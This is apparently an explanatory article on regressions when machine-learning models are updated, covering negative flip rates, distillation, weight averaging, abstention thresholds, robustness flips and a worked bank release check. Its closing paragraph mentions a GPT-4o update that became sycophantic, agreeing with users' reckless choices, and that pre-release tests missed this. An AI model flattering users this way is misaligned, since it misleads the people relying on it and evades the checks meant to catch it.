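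A threshold that loses no right answers on the calibration questions can still lose some on other questions. If a new group of images comes from the same source as the 183 calibration groups, it can lose a right answer only if it has the lowest-scoring right answer of all 184 groups. Each group is equally likely to have it, so the chance is at most 1 in 184. Across the 416 test groups, that means at most about two groups with losses on average, and Zhang found none.

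Zhang then made no further changes and tested the methods on science diagrams not used in development. With ReFrain at $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the model declined 66% of unanswerable questions, up from 22%, and kept all 836 of its right answers. Ordinary abstention training raised the share to 71%, losing four right answers but correcting five wrong ones. This test alone would give a developer little reason to avoid ordinary training. All these results come from a single fine-tuned version of one small model, so another training run could change the counts.

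### Which losses come from the method?

Some loss of right answers is unavoidable as long as a few answerable questions score lower than some unanswerable ones. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5% to 1% let ReFrain decline 83% of the unanswerable questions instead of 74%, but it also raised the number of right answers lost from 8 to 70. At the default threshold, it declined 92% and lost 298. A model given ordinary abstention training fell between these last two results, declining 87.5% and losing 140, which is about the loss one would expect from the probe at the same rate of declining. The main disadvantage of ordinary training in this test is that the developer can't choose a safer setting without retraining.

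EmbLoRA's losses were more avoidable. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, ReFrain declined slightly more of the unanswerable questions (67%) and lost no right answers, though it can't match EmbLoRA's corrections. The results also depend on the information used to compute the score. When Zhang replaced the probe with a classifier based on how well image and text match, the system also lost eight right answers at $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, but declined only 57% of the unanswerable questions.

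Zhang's test counts declining an answerable question as an error, even if the model's answer would have been wrong. A user might well prefer "none of the above" to a confident mistake, so the test understates the benefit of declining in these cases. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this scoring still counts about 720 wrong answers to answerable questions as errors.

Neither a temperature nor a threshold stays valid when the model changes. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the same procedure declined 68% of unanswerable questions with the original model but only 62% after fine-tuning on answerable ones. Zhang notes that developers must set the threshold again after any change to the model, the prompt or the format of the options.

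## How can regressions be prevented or caught before release?

A developer can limit regressions by training the new version of an AI model to agree with the old one, and can look for any that remain by testing both versions before release. Higher accuracy alone doesn't prevent regressions. *Positive-Congruent Training* compared AlexNet with ResNet-152, a later and far more accurate network, and found that for 3% of the ImageNet test photographs, AlexNet's answer was right and ResNet-152's was wrong.

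### Copying the old model's outputs

A simple idea is to give extra weight in training to the examples the old model got right. This hardly helped on ImageNet, and on a collection of plant and animal photographs it raised the negative flip rate (NFR) from 7.8% to 11.1%.

Distillation worked better. It trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, which contain more information than the correct label alone. But plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced focal distillation, which copies most strongly where the old model was right. For each training example, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

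$$-\ln p + w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the new model gives to the correct class, and $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' lists of logits. The last factor is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The weight $w$ was 6 for examples the old model got right and 1 for the others.

The researchers tested this by training ResNet-18, a small network design, twice on ImageNet. The last row of the table compares two groups of 16 such networks, with the logits averaged within each group.

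| Training of the new version | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight where the old version was right | 30.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Plain distillation | 30.2% | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.2% | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averages of 16 networks | 26.1% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the negative flips and raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. But when the researchers raised the weight from 6 to 21 for the examples the old model got right, the error rate rose to 33.6% and the negative flip rate to 6.9%, which is worse than with ordinary training.

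### Why averaging several networks reduces flips

An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The two ensembles in the table shared only their design and training data, yet they disagreed less than any other pair, because averaging removes much of the randomness that each network gets from its seed.

Suppose a network's margin on a certain photograph (the lead of the right class over its closest rival) averages 0.5 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a single network gets the photograph right 69% of the time. When one network replaces another that was trained separately, the chance of a negative flip, where the old network is right and the new one is wrong, is 0.69 × 0.31, or 21%. Averaging 16 networks leaves the mean margin at 0.5 but divides the standard deviation by four, so the ensemble is right 98% of the time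 and the chance of a negative flip between two such ensembles is only about 2%.

For a photograph with a mean margin of −0.5, a single network is right 31% of the time and an ensemble only 2%, so the chance of a negative flip again falls from 21% to 2%. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of photograph, accuracy is 50% with or without averaging, but the NFR falls by nine tenths because the ensembles get mostly the same photographs wrong.

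The ImageNet results fit this account. As the ensembles grew, their error rates soon levelled off, while the NFR kept falling. But the developer has to run 16 networks for every photograph, and the old version must already be an ensemble too. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore treats ensembles as a benchmark for methods that need less computation, not as something to use on a large scale.

### Averaging the parameters of the old and new models

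It is cheaper to average parameters, because the result is a single model. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, did this with text classifiers whose developers had collected more training data. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of a model, the released version is

$$\theta = \alpha \, \theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \theta_{\text{new}}$$

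Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the old one. The developer can try different values after training, and could raise $\alpha$ later if users complain about new errors.

This works only if the new model starts from the old one's parameters. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may then produce a different function. For example, a network with two ReLUs can output its input $x$ by computing ReLU($x$) − ReLU(−$x$). If a second network does the same with its two ReLUs swapped, averaging the two networks' parameters sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. When Schumann and colleagues instead retrained from the general language model that the old classifier had started from, the new classifier was three times as far from the old one, and most weighted averages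 of the two had low accuracy.

The table shows the accuracy and NFR of each version.

| Texts | Old accuracy | Retrained from the general model | Trained further from the old model | Averaged with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 81.8% | 83.4%, NFR 3.3% | 83.2%, NFR 2.8% | 83.4%, NFR 1.4% |
| Banking questions | 82.8% | 86.2%, NFR 3.0% | 86.3%, NFR 1.6% | 85.5%, NFR 0.8% |
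| News articles | 85.0% | 88.0%, NFR 3.4% | 88.3%, NFR 2.4% | 88.0%, NFR 1.5% |

Starting from the old model prevented some flips, and averaging prevented more. Schumann and colleagues say that averaging keeps the improved accuracy, but they judge this by whether the confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient standard. On the banking questions, the averaged model lost 0.7 of the 3.4 points that retraining had gained.

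The method was less reliable when the new data included new categories. For news articles, with a fourth topic added to the original three, the averaged model had an NFR of 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining. The old model has never seen the new topic, so moving towards its parameters soon destroys accuracy on it.

### A compatibility adapter for language models

Companies often specialise a language model for a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaving the base model unchanged. When a new base model comes out, they have to train a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues add a further round of training, called MUSCLE, which starts from the new adapter and checks the model's prediction for each token of the training text. Training then moves the token probabilities towards those of the old specialised model where the prediction is wrong, and towards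 those of the new specialised model where it is right.

| Update | Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MUSCLE | NFR, ordinary | NFR, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2 | Language understanding | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 → 2 | Physical common sense | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | School mathematics | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | Language understanding | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
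| Phi 1 → 1.5 | School mathematics | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40% reduction in negative flips, comes from the first row. Higher accuracy explains some of this reduction, because a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones. Relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models, much like an ensemble.

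MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.4% of the problems. Copying it prevented almost no flips and lowered accuracy by three points.

### Models that gain new classes

Updates that add classes cause more negative flips than most other updates. When *Positive-Congruent Training* doubled the number of ImageNet classes from 500 to 1,000, the negative flip rate fell only from 8.1% to 7.1% with focal distillation and to 6.7% with ensembles of four networks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* attributes the difficulty to shrinking margins. More classes share the same space, so an old class is closer to its nearest competing class, and a smaller shift can change the answer.

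The proposed remedy adds a fixed number $k$ to the logits of all new classes during training and removes it afterwards. With one old and one new class, the loss on a photograph of the old class becomes

$$\ln(1 + e^{-(m - k)})$$

where $m$ is the margin without the addition. With $k = 1.5$, the value used for ImageNet, the network needs a margin of 3.5 to reach the loss that a margin of 2 would normally give. Training therefore pushes old classes further from the new ones. For a photograph of the new class the effect is reversed, and a margin of 0.5 is enough.

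The method also uses focal distillation from both the old model and a reference model trained normally on all 1,000 classes, to avoid losing too much accuracy on the new classes. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18. The errors on new classes can be calculated from the published figures for the old classes and for all classes, because the test has the same number of photographs for old and new classes.

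| Training | Errors, old classes | Errors, new classes | Errors, all classes | NFR, old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| Focal distillation | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| Margin-preserving | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% | 6.1% |

A third of the negative flips disappeared and the overall error rate stayed the same. But the error rate on the new classes was 3.5 points higher, which doesn't show up in either the overall rate or the NFR. A developer who updated the model mainly to add those classes might not accept that trade-off. The method also requires training the extra reference model and finding a suitable $k$, which was 4 for the smaller CIFAR-100 photographs.

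### Does loyalty to the old model preserve its errors?

With all these methods, a model trained to resemble its predecessor may also keep its predecessor's mistakes. Focal distillation is meant to avoid this, but the researchers found that it worked poorly if the new model copied the old one only on examples the old one got right. The NFR was then 5.3%, compared with 2.8% when they gave the other examples some weight too. They explain that the new model needs to learn from all the examples to reproduce the old one's behaviour.

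The published results also show how many improvements were lost. The positive flip rate equals the accuracy gain plus the negative flip rate (NFR), so it can be calculated for three updates from a ResNet-18.

| New network | NFR, ordinary | NFR, focal distillation | Positive flips, ordinary | Positive flips, focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.4% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
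| ResNet-50, with twice the training data | 3.6% | 2.4% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

In the first row, focal distillation gave up about one improvement for each loss it prevented. In the last row, it gave up more than four, because the new model was much better than the old one and copying the old one undid more of that progress. Focal distillation would be worth using there only if a new error did over four times as much harm as a corrected error did good. That could be true of a product whose users have learned exactly when to rely on it, but it is unlikely to be true of every product.

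The objection doesn't hold in every case. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on the test of physical common sense, MUSCLE slightly increased positive flips while cutting negative ones by 34%, even though it follows the old model wherever the adapter errs, including where the old model is also wrong. Following the old model only where it was right cut negative flips by just 20%. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could also pass on the old model's biases, which they didn't test for.

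Preserving the old model's correct answers is hardest to justify when an update is meant to remove a false cue. In the earlier example with three cues, 17.4% of answers were right only because of cue B. Penalizing the model for losing those answers would push it to use B again. None of the training experiments described here tested this kind of update, so their results don't show how well the methods would work for it.

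### When accuracy survives but robustness doesn't

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model fail, such as a photograph with alterations too small to notice. A model is robust on an input if no change of a permitted size makes it give a wrong answer. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that updates can also cause regressions in robustness.

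Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03. Making the old model misclassify a certain photograph takes a change of 0.05, but for the new model 0.02 is enough. Both models classify the original photograph correctly, so comparing their answers on it doesn't reveal the problem, even though an attacker can now fool the new model and couldn't fool the old one. Angioni and colleagues call this a robustness negative flip. They found such flips between image classifiers even when the new one was more robust on average, and these flips seldom coincided with ordinary negative flips.

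To count these regressions, a tester has to attack each version separately, because a change to the input that causes an error in one model may not cause one in the other. The accuracy of the count also depends on how well the attack finds weaknesses. If it misses a weakness in the old model, the tester may count that weakness as new when it shows up in the new model. If it misses one in the new model, the tester can overlook a real regression.

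Angioni and colleagues' remedy is to train the new model on attacked images with a loss that has three parts. One rewards the right answer, another keeps the outputs close to those of an existing, more robust model, and the third keeps them close to the old model's outputs on attacked images that the old model got right. They report that this reduced both kinds of flip more than the methods they compared it with. Attackers keep looking for weak points in spam filters and malware detectors, so checking only ordinary accuracy in these systems would miss the regressions that matter most.

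### Can a system predict which answers will regress?

Training methods don't prevent every negative flip, and customers who buy access to a model can't retrain it. If a system could detect risky requests as they arrived, it could send them to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested this on six benchmarks and six updates of open models. They treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because it was such a large improvement.

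The simplest signal tested is the new model's confidence. Another, called likelihood drift, compares how probable the new model's answer is under the old and new models. If the answer is much more probable under the new model, the update has changed something that matters for this request.

They measured each signal by AUC, here the chance that it ranks a negative flip as riskier than a case that isn't one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 for the five ordinary updates. But this counts only questions that the old model got right, and a system in use can't identify those. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model may be wrong, but doesn't indicate whether the old one was right.

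On the same test, directly comparing the two models' answer probabilities gave an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00, but it did little more than detect that the answer had changed. The AUC was high because any change from a right answer to a multiple-choice question is a negative flip. Across all questions, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.77.

Comparing the two versions helped most often with programs and hard mathematics. When Qwen 2.5 replaced Qwen 2, likelihood drift had an AUC of 0.80 on one programming test, and 0.76 when Sheng and Lu included the problems the old model had failed. But the same signal could be close to useless on another test or for another update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

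Sheng and Lu suspect that no signal was best in every case because the form of the answer matters. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so its probability captures most of the information the model can provide about it. This doesn't hold for a program, because a single bad line can break it. Their hypothesis doesn't explain why results also differed between updates on the same test.

### Sending risky requests to the old model

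Sheng and Lu then simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Choosing the requests at random would repair about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update | Test | Flips repaired, using new model's confidence | Flips repaired, comparing the versions | Change in accuracy, comparing the versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | School mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
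| Llama 3 → 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Comparing the versions repaired far more flips than chance would in all three cases, but accuracy rose in only one. It rose by 1.8 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

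Accuracy hardly improved because going back to the old model also loses the new one's improvements. On the school mathematics test, the switch from Qwen 2 to 2.5 caused 45 negative flips and, judging by the rise in accuracy, roughly 165 positive ones. When only one version was right, it was the new one nearly four times out of five. If a signal detects only disagreement, using it to switch back to the old model will therefore lose more right answers than it recovers.

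Comparing versions also takes a lot of compute, because the old model has to process every request to produce the signal, even though the system uses its answer for only one in ten. In the Gemma example, the old model had to write a complete answer each time.

### A release check with invented numbers

A developer can avoid some of these problems by deciding before release which kinds of request the old model should keep handling. For example, a bank that wants to replace the language model behind its customer assistant could set its limits before looking at any results, as Zhang did by fixing the permitted share of lost answers before choosing a threshold for abstention.

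The bank starts with 40 cases that the assistant must always handle correctly, such as a customer reporting a stolen card. It runs each case 60 times with the new model and allows at most one failure per case. If the model's true failure rate on a case were 8%, it would have only a 4% chance of passing that case. If the model failed each case once in a thousand attempts on average, the bank would still reject it about 7% of the time, because any of the 40 cases could fail twice by chance. A rule that allowed no failures would reject such a model about nine times out of ten.

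The bank then asks both versions 1,000 ordinary questions, 50 times each, and counts reliable changes with a procedure like Xu and Wu's. The bank allows answers to become reliably worse on no more than 5% of the questions in any group.

| Group | Questions | Old average | New average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 500 | 86% | 89% | 9% | 3% |
| Mortgages | 300 | 80% | 84% | 10% | 4% |
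| Lost cards | 200 | 90% | 85% | 3% | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 85.0% | 86.7% | 8.1% | 4.9% |

The new model fails the limit for lost cards, although its overall figures look acceptable, with a higher average and fewer than 5% of the questions reliably worse. The bank could reject it, or use it for payments and mortgages and keep the old model for lost cards. Using both models this way would average 87.7%, better than either model alone.

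This kind of fallback doesn't require predicting individual flips. But the assistant must recognise what a request is about, and the bank must keep both models running for as long as the old one is available. The bank should also confirm the old model's lead on fresh questions. It chose the group because the old model did better there, and part of that lead may be luck.

The test should cover the whole assistant, because the language model isn't the only part that can cause a regression. Many assistants use a retriever, a component that searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies negative flips when a developer replaces only the retriever. If the new retriever misses the right page of the bank's terms, which the old one found, the assistant may give a wrong answer even though its language model hasn't changed.

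Even a thorough check finds only the kinds of failure it measures. If the bank measures only whether answers are correct, it won't notice that the new model has begun to agree with customers who want to make a reckless investment. Running each question 500 times instead of 50 wouldn't help. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in a GPT-4o update for the same reason. Once someone notices such behaviour, the bank can add a test for it, but that protects only later releases.
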